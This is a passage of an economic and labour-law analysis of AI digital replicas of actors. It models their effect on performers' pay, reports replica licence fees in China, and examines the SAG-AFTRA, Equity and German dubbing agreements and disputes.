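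A limit on how many jobs the star's replica may do would preserve the others' earnings of 120. Only the star, or a union that can bind her, can agree to that limit, and she would give up most of her gain. Refusing a replica altogether would also be risky for her. If the others have replicas and she doesn't, she can charge only 2 for each of her 10 live jobs, so she earns 20.

Some legal scholars object to giving stars this kind of right. Adler discusses Michael Madow's argument that the public and the media help create a star's image, so the star shouldn't control every use of it. Madow's example is a greeting card that showed John Wayne in lipstick, which Wayne's children cited as an abuse when they supported a publicity-rights bill in New York. Adler adds an economic argument that nobody can become a well-known symbol overnight, so the prices stars charge are probably inefficiently high.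 In the 40-job example, the star's right does transfer money to her from buyers without improving any performance. But the objection is more convincing for a greeting card than for a replica, because the card didn't compete with Wayne for acting jobs.

### When a company owns the star's replica

The example so far assumes that the star sells her own replica. If she instead assigned the rights to a studio years ago for a flat fee, the studio collects the 240 and she has to compete with her own replica.

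The performer might keep some work. The studio can leave her 10 jobs and sell the other 30 at 6 each, for a total of 180. If it charges all buyers the same price, it would earn more by undercutting her and taking all 40 jobs only if she asked for more than 4.50 per job, since 40 jobs at 4.50 also bring in 180. So she can earn up to 45 from her 10 jobs, which is less than the 60 she made before replicas existed.

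If the studio owns the replica but needs the performer's consent to use it, they have 180 to divide, which is 240 minus the 60 she earns without a deal. With the 20% bargaining share from the film example, she gets 96 in total and the studio gets 144.

What a star earns from a replica depends heavily on whether she needs the studio. She can usually record enough speech for a new voice model herself, and if she can sell that replica directly, an intermediary has little to offer her beyond customers. But a replica of an older star's face at 25 has to be made from old footage, which somebody else probably owns.

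An intermediary with rights in many performers can also stop their replicas from competing with each other. If one company controls replicas of the star and of everyone else, it has no reason to let the cheaper replicas lower the star's price to 2. It can keep charging 6 and earn 240, whereas separate sellers would have earned 80 in total. A record label with a large catalogue is well placed to do this.

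### What performers have been paid

China has the busiest market in replicas of ordinary people. Officials announced in September that AI had generated more than 90% of the 430,000 ultrashort dramas released there in the first eight months of 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026). Since about May, platforms have let people list their faces for use in advertisements and these dramas, taking about 30% of the fee.

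Production companies also approach performers directly. For *开价数百到上千元 AI短剧催生“买脸”生意*, 朱 (2026) interviewed actors and directors about these offers. *明星AI授权，进入算账时间* (虎嗅, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives prices for better-known actors. Ten thousand yuan is about $1,500.

| Whose likeness | What the buyer gets | Fee in yuan | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary person | One short video | About 100 | Sixth Tone |
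| Actor | A year's use | 500 | 朱 |
| Actor | Permanent use | 500 to 1,500 | 朱 |
| Professional actor on a platform | One licence | Up to 10,000 | Sixth Tone |
| Well-known supporting actress | Three promotional videos | 10,000 | 虎嗅 |

Permanent use costs little more than a year's use. Perhaps buyers expect to tire of a face quickly, or perhaps sellers have too little bargaining power to charge for the extra years. The actor who was offered 500 yuan for a year calculated that this was less than two yuan a day. She had no acting work at the time, but she turned it down because she was afraid that she would come across a drama one day and not recognise herself.

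Even these fees overstate what most people earn, because many who list their faces get few or no requests. Wang Jinlin, a model in Guilin, joined a platform in May and told Sixth Tone that no studio had asked for her. A production executive told the state broadcaster CCTV that companies mainly want celebrities and popular short-drama performers. A director told Zhu that companies use the unknown faces they buy almost entirely for extras.

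As the theory predicts, an ordinary face is worth almost nothing when anyone can be copied. There is less evidence that stars are taking over the work. In April the streaming company iQiyi announced an AI library with more than 100 performers, but several of the stars named online as members denied having signed any AI authorisation. An agent told 虎嗅 that top performers remain cautious and that the agents of third- and fourth-tier actors are the most eager.

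Retired and older stars have been more willing. Joey Wong, who left the screen 22 years ago, licensed her appearance in her twenties to the game company NetEase. "We are using AI, not being used by AI," she said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Joey Wong on use of her likeness in online game* (2026). The Hong Kong actor Lawrence Ng, 62, sold a production company the right to recreate him at 20 for a film in which he doesn't act, according to AsiaOne's *Lawrence Ng sells image rights to AI film, gets paid without acting* (2026). He was happy with the film and the pay. Adler's theory explains these deals better than Rosen's, because the buyers are paying for faces audiences remember and don't need either star to perform.

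Famous performers also get better terms. Qi Wei, an actress whose AI double stars in an animated series, kept ownership of the double and final approval over its use, and she produces the series. Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey made deals with the voice company ElevenLabs, as The Independent's *Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine sign deal with AI company* reported. Companies that want Caine's voice must request approval for their projects, according to TechSpot. Extras in China, by contrast, often get a low one-off payment for a package of rights, as 虎嗅's *从吴启华到王祖贤，AI肖像授权这门生意没那么简单* (2026) describes.

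Most of the reported fees come from the middle and bottom of the market, and many are asking prices or recollections. They may also be low because enforcement is weak. The agent who spoke to 虎嗅 had submitted more than ten documents to get unauthorised copies of one client taken down, and by the time the complaint succeeded, people had already watched the videos. When a performer joins a licensed library, the platform takes over that work. A star who has a formal consent right but struggles to enforce it is close to the bottom row of the 40-job table, and she may accept a small fee because the alternative is to be copied for free.

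Evidence on lost work is thinner still. Li and Li (2026), in *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*, interviewed Luo Xinyuan, 21, who spent more than a year as a short-drama actress and now plays a martial-arts heroine at a tourist site. She blames AI in part, but also thinks the old fast-paced stories were hard to sustain. Nobody seems to have compared performers' earnings in places or trades that got replicas at different times for reasons unrelated to earnings, as Koenig did for television.

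### Presence, overexposure and synthetic rivals

Audiences may want the real person, which helps the star but protects other performers less than one might expect. Suppose buyers value the star in person at 12, the others in person at 10, and the star's replica at 8. Since the replica costs nothing to run, she can sell it for 2 and leave each buyer 6 ahead. She earns 60 from ten live jobs and 60 from thirty replica jobs, and the others still get no work. The others keep their jobs only if buyers value the replica below 6 or if it is expensive to run. Buyers probably value replicas that little in theatre and live music, but they may value them more for a car dealer's voice-over.

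A star may also limit how many jobs she and her replica do. Active young actors in China have held back partly because they fear that AI versions will use up their fame, 虎嗅 reported in August. Suppose the star's value falls by 0.2 for every job she or her replica does beyond the tenth. She then earns the most by stopping at 20 jobs, where her price is 4 and she earns 80. The other performers keep 20 jobs and also earn 80.

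But a company that owns her replica, and has no stake in her live career, would go further and sell 15 replica jobs on top of her 10 live ones, which pushes the price down to 3. The company makes 45, and her live earnings fall from 60 to 30. Qi Wei's final approval and the short licences now common in China, often for one to three months, give performers some defence against this.

Stars have less defence against synthetic performers. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) reports that producers of AI dramas can already get distinctive faces by generating and refining images until one has memorable flaws. If buyers value a free synthetic performer at 10, the star's price falls to 2, just as it does when everyone has a replica. If they value it at 11, she earns a total of 40 from all 40 jobs, less than the 60 she made before the technology existed, and her consent right doesn't help.

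Adler's theory suggests that stars may keep some advantage here, since a new face has no history with the audience. But audiences can become familiar with an invented character too, and Li and Li report that some AI characters in China already have fans and brand endorsements. The British studio Particle6 is developing a feature film, *Misaligned*, with its synthetic performer Tilly Norwood in the lead. Nordqvist (2026), in *Will Hollywood’s next movie star be AI?*, describes it as a test of whether audiences will pay to watch a performer who exists only through software and the people behind her.

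## What the SAG-AFTRA agreements require

Producers can still turn away an actor who refuses a scan, as SAG-AFTRA told its members in 2024, and the terms it negotiated in 2026 did not change that. But the agreements limit how much a producer can ask an actor to sign while she is still trying to get the job, and they set a minimum price for some of what the producer asks for later.

The most important agreement covers film and television. SAG-AFTRA reached it in 2023, after a strike, with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. The two sides amended it in 2026, and members ratified the amended version on June 4 with 91.42% in favour. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* (Fuster, 2026) puts turnout at 19.25%. These contracts usually last three years, but this one lasts four. The studios proposed the extra year for stability,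 according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), so the AI clauses have to remain adequate until June 2030.

### Consent when hired and consent later

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) sets the basic rules for employment-based replicas, which a studio makes with the performer's participation during a job. The studio must tell her about the scan 48 hours ahead, or when it hires her if that leaves less time. She must consent in writing, and sign or initial that consent separately from the rest of her contract. The agreement also requires the consent clause to be "clear and conspicuous". Bold type or capitals can meet that requirement, but in SAG-AFTRA's view they can't replace the separate signature.

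The studio needs the performer's further consent to use the replica, based on a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. For the film she is joining, though, the studio can put both consents into the employment contract. It can offer her the part, the scan and the replica scenes as one package, and hire somebody else if she objects. This is the bundled deal in the bargaining model, where a right to refuse does not raise her pay.

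Before using her replica in any other film, the studio must get her consent and bargain separately over the use. It can't get this consent when it hires her. The exception is a set of projects that the studio identifies from the start, such as a trilogy. She can consent to all three films at once if the studio describes the use in each. Even then, her consent covers a later film only if the studio employs her on it or she dies before production begins.

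Much falls outside these rules. A studio does not need consent where a scene remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", or for post-production work such as noise reduction, cosmetic fixes and "an adjustment in dialogue". It can also use replicas for stunts too dangerous for a person and for shots where the actor is unrecognisable. The replica provisions do not cover performance-capture actors, whose movements and expressions drive digital characters.

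The phrase "as scripted" allowed a producer to rewrite a scene after the shoot and argue that the replica was only following the script. Under the 2026 agreement, "scripted" refers only to a script that the actor received by her last day on the scene, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). In 2023 the studios kept the right to make an actor's replica speak another language without her consent, but the new agreement requires her consent for productions that start shooting from July 2027.

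The rules are less clear for actors with older scans. SAG-AFTRA told them that a clause in an old contract permitting use of a "simulated likeness" is void where it conflicts with the union agreement, and that studios need new consent for any new use. But the section on employment-based replicas applies only to contracts signed from about March 2024. If a studio uses an older scan in a new film, the scan probably counts as an independently created replica, which also requires consent but had no minimum price until 2026.

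### Which uses have a minimum price

Time in the scanner counts as work time. If the studio calls an actor in on a day when she isn't otherwise working, it pays her for the day, or for half a day if it picked the date to suit her schedule.

When a studio uses a performer's digital replica in scenes she would otherwise have performed in person, it pays her for the days she would have worked. The studio estimates the number of days itself, in good faith and using "objective criteria". If it hires an actor for one day and uses her replica for work that would have taken her four more, she receives five days' pay, at her own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. She also earns residuals, the payments performers receive when a production reaches further markets, as if she had worked all five days.

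An actor gets no extra pay for her replica's work if her fee already covers the days she would have spent doing it herself. The agreement gives the example of a performer in a major role on an hour-long programme who works three days while her replica does the equivalent of another three. Minimum pay for that kind of role covers eight days, so her fee already includes all six. She loses no money, but the studio keeps any savings from using the replica.

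Most of the minimums do not cover performers under Schedule F, the part of the agreement for highly paid performers. The 2023 terms raised its main thresholds to a guarantee of $80,000 for a film, $45,000 for a television programme of an hour or longer, and $37,500 for a half-hour one. Some performers qualify by weekly salary instead. A studio owes a Schedule F performer nothing extra for the scan or for replica scenes in the same film. No minimum applies when it uses her replica in another film either, but it must still get her consent and bargain with her.

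The exception makes sense for a star, since audiences want her in particular and a minimum of a day's pay doesn't affect what she can charge. But $80,000 is well short of star money, and a supporting actor who reaches it may be quite easy to replace. If a replica does ten days' work in place of an actor on a one-day contract, the studio owes her for ten more days, whereas it owes an actor with an $80,000 guarantee only what she negotiated for the replica's work.

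An actor paid below the Schedule F threshold gets at least the union's daily minimum when her replica appears in another film. For the original film, her pay depends on how many days of work the replica replaces. For other films, the agreement sets a rate but no method for counting days, so what she should be paid when her replica plays a whole role is open to dispute.

### Replicas made without the performer's participation

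The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the performer's "physical participation". This was a weakness because a studio may be able to build a good replica from existing footage. The union seems to have read the definition more broadly. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Digital Replicas* (2024) says only that a studio "might" ask for participation. The 2026 agreement settles the matter by counting a replica built from the picture's own footage as employment-based, with the same rules, even if nobody scanned the actor.

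An independently created replica is made outside the performer's employment on the production that uses it. A performer might make one herself and license it to a producer, or a studio might build one from her old films. Under the 2023 agreement, the studio had to get written consent and bargain over the use, but the agreement set no minimum price, and the studio owed only pension and health contributions on top of the negotiated amount. Since 2026, the studio has had to pay at least the daily minimum for a principal performer, plus residuals if a person giving the same performance would earn them. It does not need consent where the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, would protect the use, for instance in a parody or a docudrama.

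For both kinds of replica, consent outlives the performer unless she explicitly limits it. If an actor consents to a replica in all three films of a trilogy and dies after the first, her consent remains valid for the other two, though she may not have thought about that when she initialled the clause. If she never gave consent, the studio must ask whoever controls her rights, usually her estate. If it can't find that person, it asks the union, which has promised to make sure that the studio has really looked.

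### Background actors

A studio must give background actors the same notice as principal performers and get their consent with a separate signature. It can't get their consent for other films when it hires them, and the trilogy exception doesn't apply to them. If the studio uses a background actor's replica in a principal role, it must pay her a principal's minimum rate for the days she would have worked. If the replica only fills out a crowd in the same film, the agreement requires no payment beyond what she earned for the scan.

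A later production that uses a background actor's replica owes her at least the background minimum. That minimum has been $231 a day since July 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026), a guide for low-budget filmmakers. A background actor in Kreuzer's position today could therefore expect to be asked for consent, and paid at least $231, before her replica appeared in another series. But she is also the easily replaced performer in the bargaining model. Audiences don't remember her face, so appearing in one production doesn't make her harder to replace in the next. If she asks for $400, the studio can use someone else's replica for $231.

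The agreement also includes protections for background actors' jobs. Union terms cover a set number of background actors each day. In 2023, one of the two background schedules raised that number from 57 to 85 on films and from 22 to 25 on television. A studio can't use replicas to meet that number or to avoid hiring the people they depict. This protection ends after the 85th background actor on a film. The replica rules don't cover "tiling", in which a studio copies footage of a small crowd to fill a stadium.

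### Commercials and video games

The Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies, agreed a new contract with the union in spring 2025. *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025) notes that it did so without a strike. According to a summary by SAG-AFTRA (2025), the producer must make reasonable efforts to get a performer's consent to a scan 48 hours ahead, or 24 hours for a late hire. If it first asks on the day and she refuses in good faith, it can send her home but must pay her for the day, which is a small penalty for asking late. If the producer already knows about the replica, it must also mention it in the casting notice, so she may be able to avoid the job before spending time on it.

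The commercials contract is looser than the film agreement about future work. When an advertiser hires a performer, it can get her consent to use her replica in commercials it hasn't made yet, as long as it describes the replica's performance in each. The later commercials must be for the same product line, and their production must start while the advertiser still has the right to run the first one, a right that lasts at most 24 months. Each new commercial counts as a new engagement of the performer, so the union's minimum fees should apply.

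For several months after the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract took effect, producers had no standard consent form, so they wrote their own. The union and the advertisers have since drafted one. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Importance Of Digital Replica Consents Under The SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* (2026) explains that the form has separate parts for making a new replica, using an existing one, and authorising particular commercials. Producers name the source on the form if they want to build the replica from another advertiser's commercial or from a non-union one. The performer can ask for a copy of the finished commercial.

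Once an advertiser has hired 45 registered extras for a commercial on a given day, it can fill the rest of the crowd with unregistered people. Under the memorandum that SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with the advertisers, replicas don't count towards the 45.

Under the agreement that members ratified in July 2025, video game companies pay by the line, at roughly ten words a line, so a company that generates 3,000 words of dialogue with an actor's voice replica owes her for about 300 lines. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's reading of the full text, the description she signs must also cover some uses specific to games. The company must tell her whether the replica will generate speech live in response to players, and whether it will use profanity or racial slurs.

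For most uses, a game company can't get consent for future games when it first hires an actor. That would rule out much of what Equity feared from the Galaxy casting call, where a single contract could have given the publisher an AI voice for the sequel. The company must also report within 90 days of release which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. A similar report would help a background actor find out what happened to her scan.

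| Issue | Film and television, 2023 | Film and television, 2026 | Commercials, 2025 | Video games, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form of consent | Separate signature, "reasonably specific" description | Same | Same | Same |
| Can the producer get consent for later projects at hiring? | No, except for principals in a named set such as a trilogy | Same | Yes, for the same product line and a limited time | Not for most uses |
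| Pay for using the replica | Days of work replaced, with exceptions such as Schedule F | Same | Counts as a new engagement | By the line for voices |
| Replica from outside the job | Consent, with the price left open | Consent, daily minimum and residuals | Same rules as for other replicas | Consent and bargaining in most cases |

Members ratified new, separate agreements for animation in October 2026, with 94.5% in favour, according to Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. These cover the same four years as the film and television agreement and raise wages by 12.6% over that time. Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, also reports expanded AI protections. Voice actors in animation already had some rights beyond those in the film and television terms.

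### Synthetic performers and training

Nobody can veto the use of a synthetic performer. In 2023, the studios agreed only to notify the union when they used one in a human role that would otherwise have gone to a union performer, and to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" meant the union might get nothing.

Before the 2026 talks, observers expected the union to demand that any production using a synthetic performer pay into a fund what an actor would have earned in the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax", after the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources said the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

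The studios instead accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. The two sides did not define that phrase, but they agreed that a producer must show that the synthetic performer adds value over both a digital replica of a union member and a member performing in person.

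This comparison matters because the other clauses make replicas more expensive. If a producer has to pay for an actor's replica but can use a synthetic performer for free, the minimum may lead the producer to choose the synthetic one. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If he is right, a producer will find it hard to argue that it needs a synthetic performer. But replicas can count as human performance for this purpose, so the clause protects actors' pay better than their time on set.

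If the two sides can't agree, the union can seek damages in arbitration, which can exceed what an actor would have earned. If damages were capped at that amount, a producer would risk little, since at worst it would pay the wage it had tried to avoid. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is awkward for a production with stages and locations booked. He also argues that uncertainty about how an arbitrator would rule is "itself a deterrent". That may be true for a large studio with a schedule to keep, but vague wording can just as easily encourage a producer that expects to win.

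The terms on training are much weaker. In 2023, the studios promised to meet the union regularly to discuss payment, "if any", for using its members' recorded performances to train systems that create synthetic performers. The 2026 agreement also requires a studio to notify the union when it sells a training licence, and to discuss the licence if the union asks. This applies only if the buyer is an unaffiliated company and the system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trains its own model, or licenses a sister company to do so, does not have to notify the union. In either case, the studio does not need performers' consent, and the agreement sets no fee.

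### Strikes, sales and scans without a reason

The 2026 agreement requires studios to have an "articulable business reason" to scan a performer, as TheWrap reported in *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. This protection is weaker than it sounds because, according to the Association of Talent Agents, studios don't have to disclose the reason automatically when they hire the performer. The rule may discourage studios from scanning everybody just in case, but a performer won't be told the reason unless she or the union asks.

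The agreements also bar studios from replacing strikers with digital replicas. A studio can't use a performer's replica during a strike if that use requires her consent and she could refuse to work. Uses that don't require consent, such as noise reduction on a finished scene, can continue. The bar doesn't cover synthetic performers, which come under separate terms on notice and "significant additional value".

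When a studio sells a replica, the buyer isn't a party to the original contract. The new agreement therefore keeps the studio responsible for what the buyer does, unless the buyer accepts the replica rules in writing and the union approves the buyer's finances. Studios must also restrict access to replicas and take reasonable steps to protect them from copying. They may not use a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sex, even if they make the child look older, and this rule has no exception for consent.

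### Enforcement

Performers and the union enforce the film and television terms through arbitration, and under the 2023 text the only remedy is money. An actor whose replica delivers a speech she finds repugnant can win damages, but the arbitrator can't make the studio cut the scene. Damages are a poor remedy if she wanted to control what people see her do, though tolerable if she mainly wanted to be paid.

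No arbitrator's ruling on the replica clauses seems to have attracted public notice. When members worried in 2024 that "reasonably specific" would let producers use vague descriptions, SAG-AFTRA replied that it was confident an arbitrator would require a specific one. It cited how the law treats the word "reasonably" elsewhere and a similar body of law on "clear and conspicuous". The prediction is sensible, but if an arbitrator instead accepted a description like "additional dialogue as the story requires", a studio could get almost any use in the same film approved on the day it hired the actor.

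### How the clauses change an actor's bargaining position

The table below sorts the main clauses, as they stood after the 2026 changes, by four of the conditions under which the bargaining model predicts consent will help.

| Clause | Disclosure | Separate from hiring | Pay floor | Collective refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan for a film | Yes | No | A day's pay, if on a separate day | No |
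| Principal's replica in the same film | Yes | Not required | Yes, below Schedule F | No |
| Principal's replica in another film | Yes | Yes, except for a named set | Yes, below Schedule F | No |
| Background replica in the same crowd | Yes | Not required | No | No |
| Background replica in another film | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independently created replica in a film | Yes | Usually, since there is no job on offer | Yes, since 2026 | No |
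| Later commercials for the same product | Yes | Not required | Yes | No |
| Voice replica in a later game | Yes | For most uses | Yes | No |
| Synthetic performer in a film | To the union | No individual consent | No fixed amount | The union bargains |
| Training licence for an outside company | To the union, in some cases | No individual consent | No | The union can only discuss it |
| Replica during a film strike | Not the purpose | Not the purpose | Not the purpose | Yes |

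The SAG-AFTRA agreements are strongest on disclosure, but hardly anyone in the noncompete experiment asked for more money, even when the clause was prominent. Actors may do better because they have agents and a union to call. Even so, the pay minimums probably raise an ordinary actor's pay more than the requirement for signed consent does.

The rule for other films comes closest to the best case in the model, which combined later consent with a floor under the hiring fee. Union scale is that floor for an actor who earns close to it. A Schedule F performer earns far more than scale, so the studio can offer much less at the start without reaching the floor. The rule should therefore be worth most to an actor who takes a part at scale and becomes hard to replace, such as an unknown in a series that turns into a hit.

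Within a single film, the minimum requires the studio to pay the actor as much for a day of her replica's work as for a day of her own, at least when the agreement calls for daily pay. The studio can still save on crew and travel, but it can't use the replica simply to pay her less. This protects her income from the film even though she had to consent to the replica to get the part.

The agreements rarely let performers refuse replicas collectively, and the exceptions mostly concern strikes. Without the 2026 bar on using replicas during a strike, a studio with enough scans could continue production with replicas of the striking performers, which would weaken the union's main source of pressure in every later negotiation.

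The commercials memorandum also includes a union membership rule, which anyone who acquires a commercial containing a member's replica must acknowledge. Under the rule, members may not consent to replica performances in any field that a SAG-AFTRA agreement covers unless the production is under that agreement. This stops one member from undercutting the others by licensing a cheap replica to a non-union producer. The ten actors in the model needed something similar to hold them to a common price. The rule doesn't apply to performers outside the union, and when two members want the same union job, the producer can still choose the one who agrees to the scan.

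## What strikes, ballots and boycotts have won

In the film example, actors who all held out for a higher fee got it, as long as something kept them from undercutting each other. American performers have struck over AI twice, against film studios and against video game companies. British actors voted to refuse body scans but never had to follow through. In Germany, many dubbing actors have turned down work from Netflix, against the advice of the union that negotiated the company's AI rules.

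### The 2023 film and television strike

SAG-AFTRA's strike against the film and television studios lasted from July 14 to November 9, 2023, longer than any earlier actors' strike against them. AI was only one of the issues. The union also wanted an 11% pay rise (the studios offered 5%), more money from streaming, and limits on self-taped auditions.

The two sides disagree about what the studios first proposed on replicas. When the union called the strike, Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, said the studios wanted to pay background actors for one day and then own the rights to their likenesses indefinitely. The studios denied this and said the proposal covered only the film the actor was working on, and that any other use would need the actor's consent and more pay.

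How much the strike won for background actors depends on whether the union or the studios are right about what the studios had offered beforehand. By the union's account, the studios had proposed a one-day buy-out, and the strike replaced it with a rule that they must get consent and pay at least the minimum before using a replica in another film. The studios say they had already offered to ask for consent, in which case the strike mainly added the minimum payment. For replicas used within a single film, background actors got little more than the studios say they had offered, though principal performers did better.

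The strike was expensive for everybody. Writers were also on strike until September 27, and the two strikes caused the biggest interruption to American film and television since the pandemic. SAG-AFTRA reduced the disruption by letting some independent films go ahead, 56 of them by July 19. It couldn't stop HBO's *House of the Dragon*, which kept filming in Britain with SAG-AFTRA members on Equity contracts, because British law doesn't allow solidarity strikes.

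### The argument over ratification

Some members thought the union had settled for too little. In Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations*, the actor Satu Runa said famous actors could bargain over a replica, but "desperate actors who want to work" would feel pressure to "just check the box". Justine Bateman was more worried about synthetic performers, which take jobs without paying union dues or contributing to the pension and health plans. She said actors should support the deal only if "they don't want to work anymore".

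Erik Passoja, a union delegate who once found his face on a video game character he hadn't played, feared for stunt performers and actors who play non-human characters. The consent rules don't cover dangerous stunts or performance capture.

In a question-and-answer session with members, Crabtree-Ireland replied that the union could not stop AI, just as people had been unable to block the printing press or the internet. "So we didn't want to waste our leverage" on something impossible, he said, according to LAist's *Some Actors Concerned About AI Provisions In SAG-AFTRA Contract*.

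This is a better reply to Bateman than to Runa. Runa complained about pressure to sign, which a union can reduce without banning AI, for example by forbidding producers to make a scan a condition of the job. The contract comes close to this for later films, but not for the film an actor is joining. Perhaps the studios would have refused that protection, or agreed to it only after a longer strike, but the impossibility of banning AI doesn't settle whether the union could have won it.

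Members ratified the deal in December 2023 with 78% in favour. The union reached its next contract, in 2026, without a strike. Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, describes the talks as free of drama and a walkout as never likely. The studios still made concessions on replicas. They wanted a fourth year without a strike, and SAG-AFTRA says it agreed to that only after they made it worthwhile. The studios may also have been keener to settle early because of the 2023 strike.

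### The video game strike

The video game strike involved far fewer people and lasted much longer. The union's contract with the main game companies expired in November 2022, and 98% of those voting authorised a strike in September 2023. About 2,600 performers walked out on July 26, 2024. The union suspended the strike on June 11, 2025, and it formally ended on July 9, when members ratified a new contract with 95% in favour.

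This dispute is better evidence about AI than the film strike, because by March 2025 the two sides had agreed on pay but were still "frustratingly far apart" on AI. At the start, Crabtree-Ireland accused the companies of trying to build a store of performances they could use without informed consent or fair pay. He said they were targeting actors who lacked the individual leverage to stop them.

Until May 13, 2025, the companies' proposals included an unlimited buy-out of a performer's replica. In the offer they made that day, which they called their "best, last and final," they dropped the buy-out and agreed to pay for a replica at rates comparable to those for the performer's own work. They also accepted limits on building replicas from recordings outside the contract, which they could otherwise have used to get around the rules. After nearly ten months, the companies had moved a long way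 on replicas. The final contract also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

The strike left some performers without work. By September 2024 the makers of 80 games had signed interim agreements on the union's terms, so members could work on those games. But by May 2025 some voice actors, including Allegra Clark, were publicly asking the union to end the strike because big companies were taking the work outside the United States. A strike also puts less pressure on a company that can generate the missing performance with AI. In the same month, the union filed a charge against a subsidiary of Epic Games for using AI to generate Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite* without notice.

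In a smaller action alongside the official strike, voice actors in games by the Chinese company HoYoverse, such as *Genshin Impact*, withheld their work to get the same AI protections and a union contract. SAG-AFTRA wanted the contract too, but HoYoverse was not among the companies it had struck. From March 2025, HoYoverse recast several of their roles. John Patneaude lost the part of Kinich to Jacob Takanashi, whom some striking actors called a scab. HoYoverse kept replacing actors who still refused to work after the main strike ended.

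### Equity's ballot on scans

Equity got an offer without anybody stopping work. In December 2025 it asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set. Reportedly, 99% of those who voted said they would, on a turnout of 75%. The ballot was indicative, so it tested support but did not authorise anyone to refuse. That would have required a formal ballot.

In November 2026 Equity and Pact, the trade body for British producers, agreed on a three-year offer that would limit replica consent to a specific project. According to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), it would also raise minimum fees for films with budgets above £50 million by 24.1% over three years. Television fees would rise by 9%. Almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer until November 30, and Equity recommended accepting it, according to Creamer's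 *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (2026). The result does not seem to be public yet.

Pact's first offer on replicas doesn't seem to be public either, so it is hard to say how much the ballot changed it. In C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*, Equity describes the terms as the first collective AI protections in British film and television. That may be slightly overstated, since Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* covers an earlier agreement for productions on the Welsh-language channel S4C. Either way, British producers had conceded little on AI before the ballot.

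Members risked nothing by voting, and saying yes in a poll is easier than refusing a casting director. Producers might still have taken the 99% result seriously. They might also have given way because replica rules in Britain would have been a fairly small concession. The American studios, which make many of the biggest productions in Britain, had worked under similar rules since 2023.

### German dubbing actors and Netflix

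The German dubbing actors' dispute is about AI training, because they already have strong consent rights over replicas. In April 2025 Netflix agreed AI rules with the actors' union BFFS. Under BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025), a company needs an actor's separate and explicit consent to use a replica of her voice in a role she wasn't hired for. It also needs her consent to make a synthetic voice from her recordings, even if nobody could recognise the voice as hers. SAG-AFTRA's film agreement gives actors no such veto over synthetic performers.

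But in another clause of the same rules, the actor gives general consent, so far as the law requires it, for her recordings to be used to help Netflix operate, optimise and improve AI systems. The Sunday Guardian reported that, according to the voice actors' association VDS, the contracts Netflix introduced in January 2026 allow training on the recordings and don't specify any payment for it.

Voice actors began refusing the contracts that month, according to *Dispute over AI clause*, a report on the German technology news site heise. The VDS backed them. In February it said a large majority of voice actors were refusing, but had no exact figures. It has since estimated that two-thirds refuse, a figure nobody has independently checked.

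BFFS opposed the boycott, warning that actors who refused would lose their roles, fees and chance of extra payments for successful productions. Heise's *Netflix Dubbing* reports that BFFS has more than 4,300 members and the VDS fewer than 700.

The two organisations also commissioned rival legal opinions. The VDS's law firm, Spirit Legal, called the general clause opaque and invalid, and said it could undermine the consent rules. The copyright scholar Artur-Axel Wandtke, writing for BFFS, said the firm had relied on incorrect legal premises and that the agreement improved actors' position. VDS members objected that Wandtke sits on BFFS's advisory board. BFFS replied that the board took no part in the negotiations.

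BFFS was right about the recasting. Netflix replaced the German voices of Hopper and Eleven in *Stranger Things: Tales From '85*, and by August it was preparing to replace those of the two leads in *Lupin*, heise reported. In November, *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reported that Netflix had changed German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat*. Several other Netflix productions came out with no German soundtrack.

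News of a new pay deal between Netflix and BFFS came on November 17. From January 2027, the yearly pot for follow-up payments rises from €475,000 to €750,000, and Netflix will contribute to pensions for the dubbing work it commissions. Schock (2026) explains in *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* that the money goes to the year's 15 most successful series and 15 most successful films. The top series gets about €71,000. If 30 actors shared that equally, each would receive roughly €2,400.

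The deal did not change the training clause. The boycott may have made Netflix more generous, since Netflix had an obvious reason to reward the actors who kept working. But an actor who refuses to sign gets no new Netflix work and no share of the payments from it.

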